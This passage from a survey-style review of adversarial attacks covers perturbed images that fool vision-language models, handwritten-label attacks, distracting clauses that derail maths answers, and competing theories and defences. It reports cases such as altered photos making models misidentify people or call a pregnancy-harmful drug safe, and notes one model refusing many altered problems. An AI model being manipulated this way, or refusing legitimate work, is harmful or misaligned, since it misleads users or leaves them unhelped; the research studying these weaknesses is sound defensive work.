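| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 88% | 48% |

The similarity column uses a lenient threshold. A judge model scores how well the answer matches the target, and any score above 0.3 out of 1 counts as a success. A 60% success rate on GPT-6 Astra therefore means that 60% of answers contained something recognisable from the target. That may be enough for an attacker who only wants a dog described as some other animal, but an attacker who needs every detail of the false scene will succeed much less often.

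Smaller changes work much less well. At 8/255 the attack succeeded on 44% to 51% of images on the GPT-6 models, and at 4/255 neither it nor any earlier attack the team tried exceeded 20% on them. Full access to the model therefore makes a big difference at 4/255, while an attacker can often do without it at 16/255, although the change is easier to see.

A low transfer rate can quickly become outdated as attacks improve. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Yuan, Mao and colleagues beat Zhao and colleagues' attack on Claude Opus 4.6 by 12.3 percentage points at the same budget of 16/255, although they ran that attack without one of its components. (MLLMs, or multimodal large language models, are here the same as vision-language models.) They also used a stricter threshold, counting only similarity scores above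 0.5 as successes. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports a new attack that succeeded on an average of 66.7% of 1,000 image pairs across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with 45.2% for the strongest earlier attack. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the new attack raised the success rate from 25.0% to 55.7%. Zhao and colleagues raised their own rate on GPT-6 Astra from 60% to 73% by adding two more open models to the set on which they computed the changes.

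The same attack succeeds more often on some models than on others. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. When Zhao and colleagues ran that attack on newer models, it succeeded on 40% of images for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol and 85% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. In a related test from *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), an attacker alters an image and its caption, and the model has to decide whether they match. One attack succeeded about 69% of the time on two small GPT-4.1 models, but 33% and 47% of the time on their GPT-5 counterparts.

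OpenAI's newer models may be more robust, or their vision encoders may resemble CLIP less than the old ones did. In the second case, changes computed on CLIP would transfer badly even if the models were just as fragile under direct attack. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the weights. On Anthropic's models, by contrast, the success rate of Zhao and colleagues' own attack rose from 67% of images on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, though the two tests used different models as judges.

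Reasoning before answering doesn't seem to help much. The same attack succeeded on 98% of images against o3, an OpenAI model that can reason about pictures. In some cases o3's output mentioned suspicious artefacts in the image but still described the false content. The GPT-6 tests used the low reasoning setting, so they don't show whether longer reasoning would have caught more.

### What the errors look like in use

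Average similarity scores don't show what a user would read. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) looked at more practical cases. The ETH Zurich team deliberately used an old method, standard projected gradient descent on CLIP encoders, to find out what an attacker could do without new ideas. Their usual perturbation budget was 8/255.

In one test, researchers altered photographs of ten public figures to make each person resemble each of the other nine, producing 90 images. Grok 4.2 named the intended wrong person in 54.4% of cases, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 48.9%, Llama 4 Maverick in 35.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.2%. All four failed to name the right person in at least 84% of cases. The researchers left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because these models decline to identify people, which prevents this error but doesn't make their vision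 more robust.

In another test, the researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events so that the encoders would associate them with the phrase "fake news". They then asked several models five times whether each picture was authentic. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview called the pictures fake every time, and Grok 4.2 did so 97.5% of the time. The rate was 67.5% for both GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick, 47.5% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The test used only eight pictures, so the models' ranking could easily change in a larger one.

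Some errors could injure people. The researchers altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, to resemble a supplement for pregnant women. Five of six models described the product as safe to take during pregnancy in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the medicine. The attack needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, large enough that a careful viewer would probably notice the changes. The researchers suspect that the printing on the box made the attack harder, because current models read text well.

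The ETH Zurich team regards these rates as lower bounds, since an attacker can test several versions in private and publish only one that works. If each version had an independent 22% chance of working, the chance that at least one of four would work is 63%. Real attempts on the same picture aren't independent, so the gain would be smaller.

Most of these tests used programming interfaces, which may process an image differently than a chat window does. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from the browser versions of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, including an altered image of a panda that all three described as a dog. These examples show that altered images can still fool models after a normal upload, but not how often this happens.

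Whether an attack transfers to other models also depends on what the attacker wants to change. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes changes that make a model's confidence a bad guide to whether its answer is right. The researchers measured this with AUROC, which is 1 when confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones and 0.5 when it is no better than guessing. AUROC fell by 0.44 to 0.76 on the model used to compute the changes, but by at most 0.05 on other models. The ETH Zurich team also notes that images designed to make a model break its rules transfer unreliably, while images designed to look like something else transfer well. Results about misrecognised objects therefore may not apply to other kinds of image attack.

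### Written labels

Some attacks require no computation. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) recounts that in 2021 Goh and colleagues found that a handwritten label on an object could make CLIP classify the object as whatever the label said. They described the model as "reading first, looking later". Researchers call this a typographic attack. Anyone with a pen can carry it out, and it works on real objects in front of a camera.

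The weakness remains five years later. *Not What You Asked For* also cites SCAM, a collection of real photographs with misleading labels, on which 99 vision-language models lost 26% of their accuracy on average. That average doesn't show how the best commercial models perform. *QuISE* (2026) describes how later researchers extended the attack from CLIP to models that answer in sentences, in some cases by having a model write a misleading label to suit the scene. According to *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), irrelevant words in a picture still bias the CLIP encoders inside many newer vision-language models.

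The weakness arises partly because the model can read text in images. *Dyslexify* (2025) identifies attention heads, small components in the later layers of CLIP, that pass information about written words to the final classification. Switching them off improved accuracy by up to 22% on pictures with a wrong label written on them and lowered it by less than 1% on ordinary pictures. It also makes the encoder worse at reading, which may be acceptable for diagnosing skin lesions but not for an assistant that people use to read documents and road signs.

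The ability to read text in images also protects models against attacks on pixels. To make Grok misidentify the subject of a news article, the ETH Zurich team had to alter the whole screenshot, including the words. If they had altered only the photograph, the model might have read the correct name in the text. A model that relied less on written words would be harder to fool with a label but might be easier to fool with altered pixels.

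### Altered text

Researchers have tested language models mostly by adding or rearranging material that shouldn't affect the answer. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a 2026 survey, reproduces an early example from Shi and colleagues (2023). Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. A language model correctly answered 24, but failed after the researchers added an irrelevant sentence about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. The survey also shows that in a 2022 test, separating the words in a function's name with underscores instead of capital letters was enough to make a model write faulty code.

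In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this more systematically with GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark built from grade-school maths problems. They turned each problem into a template so they could change the names and numbers, and they also added clauses that looked relevant but weren't. According to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), a single irrelevant clause reduced accuracy by up to 65%. That figure is for the worst-affected model, and the models tested are now old. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) lists at least five benchmarks that now test models on reasoning problems with added distractions or other controlled changes.

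More recent results differ widely between models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 fixed changes to the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. Of the eight models tested, the frontier models largely kept their accuracy. Some open-weight reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering, lost up to 54% on average across the changes and up to 100% on particular ones. Claude was an exception among the frontier models because it refused to answer many of the altered problems. A refusal is less harmful than a confident wrong answer, but it still leaves the user's problem unsolved.

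Irrelevant material can make models less accurate even when it isn't deceptive. In the same study, researchers gave models several unrelated maths problems, one after another, in a single conversation. Open-weight models with 7 to 120 billion parameters became less accurate on the later problems, although each problem was clear. The researchers suggest that a model's own earlier working acts as a distraction.

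Mistakes in a partly worked solution can also mislead a model. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), researchers planted a mathematical mistake in such a solution and had the model continue from there. Accuracy fell by 56% for Gemma 3 4B and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for Qwen3 235B. The test is more relevant to systems in which one model continues another's work than to changes in how a question is worded, which it doesn't measure. In such systems, an early mistake could spread through everything that follows.

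### Typical failures and deliberate search

The good results for frontier models on text are averages over a fixed list of changes. They show roughly what happens when users make typos or paste in untidy formatting, but they are much less useful for predicting what happens when an attacker tries many wordings and keeps the one that works. Suppose a model normally solves a problem, and each of 13 harmless rewordings has an independent 3% chance of making it fail. The average loss would be only 3%, but the chance that at least one of the 13 causes a failure would be 33%, and with 100 rewordings it would be 95%.

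Assuming independence makes these figures too high, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so a search over rewordings will find some errors that the wording didn't cause. A fair worst-case test would therefore ask the unaltered question as many times as there are rewordings and count only the additional failures.

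A more basic objection is that some rewordings change the task. People normally assume every sentence in a maths problem is there for a reason. The sentence added to the problem about Jessica doesn't affect the answer, but it is odd because it says Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago. Jessica was four then, so he was twelve, and he became a father at about fourteen. A careful reader might wonder whether they had misread the question. Changes in layout can have a similar effect. If a researcher scrambles a problem enough, the model has to decode the text before it can do the maths, and a lower score may partly measure how well it decodes.

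The objection is strong when questions are heavily rewritten or when a benchmark counts every lost point as a failure of reasoning. It is weaker when the change is only a renamed function or a plainly irrelevant clause in an easy problem, where a competent person might hesitate but would rarely get the answer wrong. Testing people on the altered questions too would settle many of these cases.

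## Why small changes fool models: the competing explanations

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial inputs exist. An explanation has to account for why models fail on these inputs but are accurate on ordinary test images, and why attacks often transfer even between models with different architectures.

### Linearity

Researchers first guessed that deep networks were too nonlinear, with many tiny pockets of wrong answers scattered through the space of possible images. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks were too linear. Developers build networks from units that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. In a nearly linear model, thousands of tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output, as in the earlier example with 150,528 pixel values.

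If this is right, wrong answers should fill broad regions, and models that learn the same task should fail in similar directions. The results fit both predictions fairly well. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten 4 steadily further along the gradient-sign direction, the wrong answers stayed stable over a wide range of distances. They also computed adversarial inputs on a deep network and gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern, agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time. Its average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the deep network, but such networks generalise poorly to new images.

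*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* tested the assumption directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of images divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation were strictly true, an image and its gradient-sign version would lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, with many others in between, and the paper concludes that the assumption is false.

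This refutes only the strict version. A function can cross many regions and bend very slightly at each border, so the number of regions doesn't show how far the output strays from a straight line. Salvatore and colleagues raise a more serious problem, which is that projected gradient descent works better than a single gradient-sign step. In a truly linear model, recomputing the gradient would not help the attacker.

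### Predictive patterns that people don't use

The linear account explains little about which directions are dangerous. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these directions correspond to real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that the feature's sign tends to match the label. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. Training rewards accuracy alone, so a model will also use features that are useful but not robust.

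A simplified version of a case they analyse shows how this can happen. Suppose one measurement averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A second, independent measurement averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two are equally informative, but the second is on a scale ten times smaller, so the most accurate classifier gives it ten times the weight. A typical member of the first class then scores 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. Lowering the second measurement by 0.2 brings the score down to zero, while the same change to the first only brings it down to 1.8. The weighting is not a mistake, because ignoring the second measurement would make the classifier less accurate.

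In their best-known experiment, the researchers trained a model on images that look mislabelled. They took each training image, chose a target class, and altered the image slightly until an ordinary model assigned it to that class. On CIFAR-10, the largest change they allowed would shift each colour value by about 2.3 brightness steps if spread evenly across the image. They then labelled the image with the target class, so a picture that people would call a cat might be labelled "deer". They trained a model from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

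| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, nine groups of animals from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class relabelled as the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the CIFAR-10 training set for the last row, every image that looked like a cat had the same wrong label, so a model that learned what cats look like would get every cat in the test wrong. The new model could reach 43.7% accuracy only by learning from the faint changes, so those changes must contain information that also helps to classify real photographs.

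Three months later, the journal *Distill* published a debate about the paper, with an introduction by Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suggested that the alterations might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features of the target class. He calculated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy in the version with random targets, which leaves most of the effect unexplained. Leakage also poorly explains the result in the last row of the table, where the robust features point towards the wrong answer.

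*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* raised another objection, that the new model merely copied the old one, which is known as distillation. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two models have different architectures, so the new model can't be copying weights. If it copies the features that the old model used, then it is doing what they hypothesized.

Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that the theory is incomplete by constructing adversarial inputs that don't transfer to other models. These inputs exploit quirks of one classifier, and a model trained on them learns nothing useful about real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist, and write in *Discussion and Author Responses* that not every model will necessarily learn the useful non-robust patterns in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created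 Equal* (2026) builds on this distinction and calls the quirks "adversarial bugs". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether the non-robust patterns are useful at all, a fair question because Ilyas and colleagues extracted them only from models trained on labelled images.

The theory also predicts that if two models use the same faint patterns, an attack on those patterns will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled images, and attacks transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from those images.

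They also tested whether changing only the training data would produce a more robust model. Starting from a model that already resisted attacks, they built new training images that kept mainly the features this model used. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs and 21.9% under attack, at the same attack budget as before, compared with 95.3% and 0% for ordinary training on the original images. The data clearly make a difference, but the comparison is somewhat circular, because the new dataset depended on a model that a special training method had already made robust.

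### The geometry of high dimensions

Some researchers suspect that the problem would exist whatever the data contained, because images have so many dimensions. In the influential paper *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that, for certain kinds of data, any boundary a classifier draws must pass close to a large share of the inputs.

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and a model errs only on one round patch that covers 1% of the surface. On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, most points are far from the patch. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, nearly all the surface lies very close to any given equator, and a typical point is only about 0.04 from the edge of the patch. That is about 3% of the typical distance between two random points, which is 1.41. A model that is right 99% of the time would therefore make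 a mistake very close to a typical input. Rearranging the errors doesn't help, because a single round patch already keeps them as far as possible from the other inputs.

This argument probably describes a real obstacle, but one that is much less severe for photographs, which aren't spread evenly over a sphere. If it applied fully to them, nobody could train a robust classifier without driving its error rate almost to zero. Ilyas and colleagues point out that reasonably robust classifiers of standard datasets exist, and one of the CIFAR-10 networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined has a robust accuracy of 71.07% at 8/255. People also classify the same images without being fooled by such small changes.

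### Interference between features

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, look for the cause inside the network. A layer stores its information as a list of numbers, and researchers often describe each concept as a direction in the space of these lists. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. Networks appear to represent more concepts than that by using directions that overlap, which researchers call superposition. If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ (of length 1), the network's reading of feature j is

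aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

The extra terms are interference. With seven features spaced evenly around a plane, increasing one feature's activation by 1 adds 0.62 to the reading of each neighbour. Interference does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many features slightly, in a combination that ordinary inputs never produce, so that the interference pushes the model towards the wrong class.

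The researchers tested this on a small artificial task in which the right answer is the class with the most evidence in the input, so they could recompute the right answer after every attack. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial input. With fewer dimensions, the attacks succeeded, and their directions matched the predicted ones with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network was linear, and the best attack on any linear network follows the same formula whether or not its features overlap.

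The transfer results are more informative. Networks trained on data without correlations each arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. Strong correlations in the data led to nearly the same arrangement in every network, and 98% of attacks transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. The researchers trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the final classification. They measured how closely the overlap between each class's direction and the attack's direction correlated with the attack's effect on that class's score. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network classified only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. Interference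 therefore explains most in networks with low accuracy. It may still matter in larger networks, because strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions that a normal network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

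### Perceptual manifolds

Goodfellow and colleagues also found in 2014 that a network trained on handwritten digits gave some digit a probability above one half for 98% of the random noise images they fed it. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues based a theory of adversarial inputs on this kind of observation.

They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images that the network confidently assigns to that class:

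PM(c) = { x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

Here p(c | x) is the probability that the network assigns to class c for image x. The set contains every image that the network confidently classifies as a cat, whether it is a photograph of a cat or just noise. The theory is that this set is so large that every image, including every photograph of a dog, is close to some image in it.

To measure how widely the set extends, the researchers collected samples from it and calculated the variance along each of their principal directions, λ₁, λ₂, … , λ_D, where D is the number of values in an image. The participation ratio is

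(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

If 100 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 100. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because one direction has most of the variance.

| Network | Values per image | Ratio for the perceptual manifold | Ratio for photographs of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
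| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

Another measure of dimension, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gives about 20 for CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the images the network confidently accepts. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. The network would then confidently classify as cats exponentially many images that no person would.

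They link dimension to distance with a toy model, in which the perceptual manifold is a d-dimensional ellipsoid (a stretched ball) at a random place in the space of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. They draw the radii evenly from 6 to 30, which makes R about 19.3. For d = 20 and D = 3,072, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509. The second is zero, because √(20/6) is only 1.8. For d = 3,072 the first term disappears and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11. Salvatore and colleagues report about 50 for this case. The difference arises because the formula replaces the ellipsoid with a ball, and a calculation for the ellipsoid itself gives about 52. For comparison, two random images have an expected squared distance of 512.

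The toy model supports the direction of the argument, but it doesn't produce distances as small as those of adversarial inputs. Changing every value by 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by a squared distance of only about 3. The result also depends on the set being both high-dimensional and very large. A full-dimensional ball with a radius of 1 would have a squared distance of about 468, nearly as much as the 20-dimensional ellipsoid.

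The main test covered 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to more than 70%. As the theory predicts, the more robust networks had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 on average for the best, although none had been trained to reduce the ratio. The squared distance from random noise to the perceptual manifold rose with robustness, from near zero to about 600. Tests on ImageNet networks showed the same trends. In the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, a few samples from the classes with the lowest ratios looked like real animals. In the network with 71.07% robust accuracy, recognisable horses, dogs and deer came from classes with ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

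### What the participation ratio measures

The way the researchers collected their samples makes these results hard to interpret. Each search began with random noise, changed it by gradient ascent to raise the probability of the chosen class, and stopped as soon as the network was confident enough. If a tiny change is enough, the sample is still almost pure noise, which varies equally in every direction. A million images of pure noise at CIFAR-10 size would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063. The figure of 3,060 for the ordinary network may therefore mostly describe the noise the searches started from.

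The same problem affects the comparison between networks. A robust network requires a larger change before it becomes confident, so the search replaces more of the noise and the ratio falls. Because dimension and distance both come from this search, they would probably be correlated even if the theory were wrong. The correlation with robust accuracy may also partly restate that robust networks are harder to push from one answer to another. The researchers found that distances from noise closely track distances from real photographs, which makes the distance results more relevant to adversarial inputs but doesn't separate distance from dimension.

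The CLIP experiment included a meaningless string of letters as a control, and its participation ratio was indistinguishable from those of real descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom". Salvatore and colleagues present this as further evidence of misalignment, and it does show that a search can make noise match almost any text. But we can learn little about how CLIP represents bedrooms from a measure that gives the same value for nonsense. The researchers also chose an odd threshold. CLIP has no class probabilities here, so they required a similarity of at least 0.6 between image and text. Ordinary photographs typically score about 0.3 against simple descriptions, so most photographs of real cats would fall outside CLIP's perceptual manifold for "cat".

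The figures of 10 to 20 for people have a different problem. They measure the variety of photographs in a dataset, while the perceptual manifold contains every image that a network would accept. People also recognise cats in drawings, in negatives and behind heavy grain. Nobody has measured the set of images that a person would call a cat, and it could be far larger than the set of cat photographs. It surely excludes most random noise, so some gap must exist, but the size of that gap is unknown.

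Finally, the relationship across networks is a correlation. One network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% still had a ratio of 3,016 for frogs, so a network can become much more robust while the ratio for one of its classes hardly falls. Most of the robust networks were also trained on adversarial inputs, which could have increased robustness and lowered the ratio separately. A better test would be to train networks specifically to shrink their perceptual manifolds and see whether they became harder to attack.

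### Data, architecture or training objective

Most of these explanations are compatible because they describe different parts of the same process. Near-linearity explains how small changes can add up, non-robust features explain why certain directions are dangerous, and interference describes one way a network can connect a harmless-looking change to the wrong class. All three predict that attacks will transfer between models trained on similar data, so evidence of transfer alone can't distinguish between them. Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features can't explain why robust networks have so much smaller perceptual manifolds. That seems too strong, since a network that ignores faint patterns would need larger changes to become confident about noise, which could also make its manifolds smaller.

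The real conflicts are over the stronger claims. Exact local linearity doesn't fit the measurements, and Nakkiran's examples show that not all adversarial inputs use patterns in the data. The claim that high dimensions make robustness impossible doesn't fit the moderately robust networks that already exist.

The explanations also differ in what a developer would have to change. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the architecture, since developers choose units that are easy to train. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to the data together with a training objective that rewards any predictive pattern, whether or not people can see it. For Stevinson and colleagues, the size of the network and the penalties used in training determine how much its features overlap, while the data determine which ones do. Gilmer and colleagues' argument concerns the shape of the data, which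 no choice of network would change. Salvatore and colleagues are more hopeful, because training produces the perceptual manifold and a different objective might shrink it. However, their theory describes what ordinary training produces without explaining why. A likely reason is that an ordinary classifier must always choose one of its classes and is never penalized for being confident about noise. Fixing only that isn't enough, because when Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to stop assigning random noise to any digit, a single gradient-sign step on the noise still fooled it.

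## Whether larger models, adversarial training or more computation cure the weakness

Developers have tried three remedies for adversarial inputs: building larger models, training models on attacked examples (adversarial training), and letting models compute longer before they answer. None has cured the weakness so far. Adversarial training has by far the best evidence, yet the best published model still gets about a quarter of small photographs wrong under attack at 8/255. Size alone seems to help more with accidental disturbances than with deliberate attacks, and longer reasoning has helped much more against attacks on text than against attacks on images.

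### Larger models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They counted how often a model misclassified an altered photograph that it had classified correctly before, and fitted a line to the results:

attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

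For a model with 100 million parameters, this gives 141.18 − 13.39 × 8, or 34.1%. For one billion parameters, it gives 20.7%. The line can't continue past about 35 billion parameters, where it reaches zero.

The amount of training data mattered much less than model size. Larger models usually train on more data, so the researchers also fitted both factors together. In that analysis, ten times as many parameters lowered the success rate by 12.53 percentage points, while ten times as many images lowered it by only 0.46. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3% of the altered images after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Models of similar size that trained on about 155 times as much data did slightly worse.

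The success rate averages results over six groups of changes: random shifts in colour and brightness, two kinds of geometric mask, manipulations with objects from other photographs, ordinary corruptions, and artistic versions of the same objects. None of these attacks used gradients to search for the most damaging change. The fit therefore describes how models cope with typical disturbances, and a model can improve a lot on those while its robust accuracy stays at zero.

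Much larger models do badly when the changes come from a search. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) used 200 photographs that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 to fool a different set of models. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B lost more than half of its accuracy on these images, and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B lost more than three-quarters. Their size didn't protect them, but this isn't a clean test of the fitted line because most of their parameters process language.

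Larger models might be more robust because a wider network could give its features more room. When Stevinson and colleagues kept the width of their small artificial networks fixed and added more features, robust accuracy fell steadily. But larger networks probably also represent more features, so the crowding may not ease much.

The evidence on language models is mixed too. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked text classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, built from the open Pythia models. Their main attack searched for ten tokens to add to the end of a text. On film reviews, it succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference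 on a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words.

Howe and colleagues did find a steady benefit from size in chat models that refuse harmful requests. They attribute it to safety training, because larger models learn more from each attacked example. If that is right, some of the robustness people credit to the size of commercial models comes from how developers trained them.

Size helps more reliably with superficial changes to text, up to a point. *FLUKE* (2025) tests three sizes of Llama 3.1 on maths problems. The paper's measure of unrobustness to spelling changes falls from 10% at 8 billion parameters to 2% at 70 billion, and stays at 2% at 405 billion. For changes involving negation, the figures are 22%, 17% and 18%. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports a modest gain from size when text is split into unusual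 tokens. On multilingual maths problems, the loss of accuracy from unusual tokens fell from 21.09% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to 16.21% for one with 14 billion, although the two models' accuracy with the usual tokens was nearly identical.

### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training data. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause within the budget:

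min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and E for the average over training examples (x, y). The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the developer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the training software approximates the solution, usually with ten steps of projected gradient descent. It then adjusts the parameters to make the correct answer more likely on the attacked image, and attacks the updated model at the next training step.

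The earlier example with two equally informative measurements, the second on a scale ten times smaller, shows why this lowers ordinary accuracy. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a classifier that weights both as well as possible is right 92% of the time. An attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.2 reduces that to 44%. The best defence is to ignore the second measurement, because the attacker can reverse the sign of its average. Accuracy under attack then rises to 79%, but ordinary accuracy falls to 84%, because the classifier no longer uses the information in the second measurement.

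### The record on CIFAR-10

The best-known result comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024). Their largest model classifies 93.68% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The model that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 scored 87.3% and 44.04%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 2024 model first on the RobustBench leaderboard for this dataset.

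That progress took a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they added 300 million synthetic ones. The whole run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though the classifier only had to sort pictures 32 pixels wide into ten kinds of object.

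The model's ordinary accuracy is also about six percentage points below that of the best ordinary models, which get nearly everything right. That comparison may exaggerate or understate how much robustness lowers accuracy, since the models differ in other ways. *VanillaBench* (2026) offers a fairer test by comparing each of 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with the ordinary accuracy of its own architecture.

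To see how far more computing could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a range of models and fitted the loss under attack with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, but E remains. The fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

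The researchers examined the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong, because a limit of 90% looks odd if people aren't fooled by these changes. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the images. The researchers counted 727 as invalid because too few of the four could confidently recognise the original object. The attack had made the object unrecognisable in some of these and had turned others into convincing pictures of something else, which fooled most of the people in the same way as the model. Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's score to 79.49%.

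Assuming people would correctly classify every image the model got right, the three human testers would average 90.46% on the full set, almost exactly the predicted limit. This agreement calls for caution, because all three testers worked on the paper and the prediction extends a curve to up to a billion times the computation of the best model. Still, the invalid images are a real problem for the benchmark. Attacks on robust models often have to change what the picture shows, but ordinary models fail on changes that look like faint noise, so invalid images don't explain the failures of ordinary models.

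### Attacks that training did not include

Adversarial training protects best against the attacks it includes. Zimmerli and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs covered with translucent geometric masks. The training made it robust to masks of other shapes, sizes and angles, but not to the same kind of mask in new colours.

Howe and colleagues found much the same with text. Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. The training also protected against a weaker attack that adds text in the same place. When the attack added text shortly before the end instead, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When the text was added at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, although the researchers ran this test only once because it was expensive.

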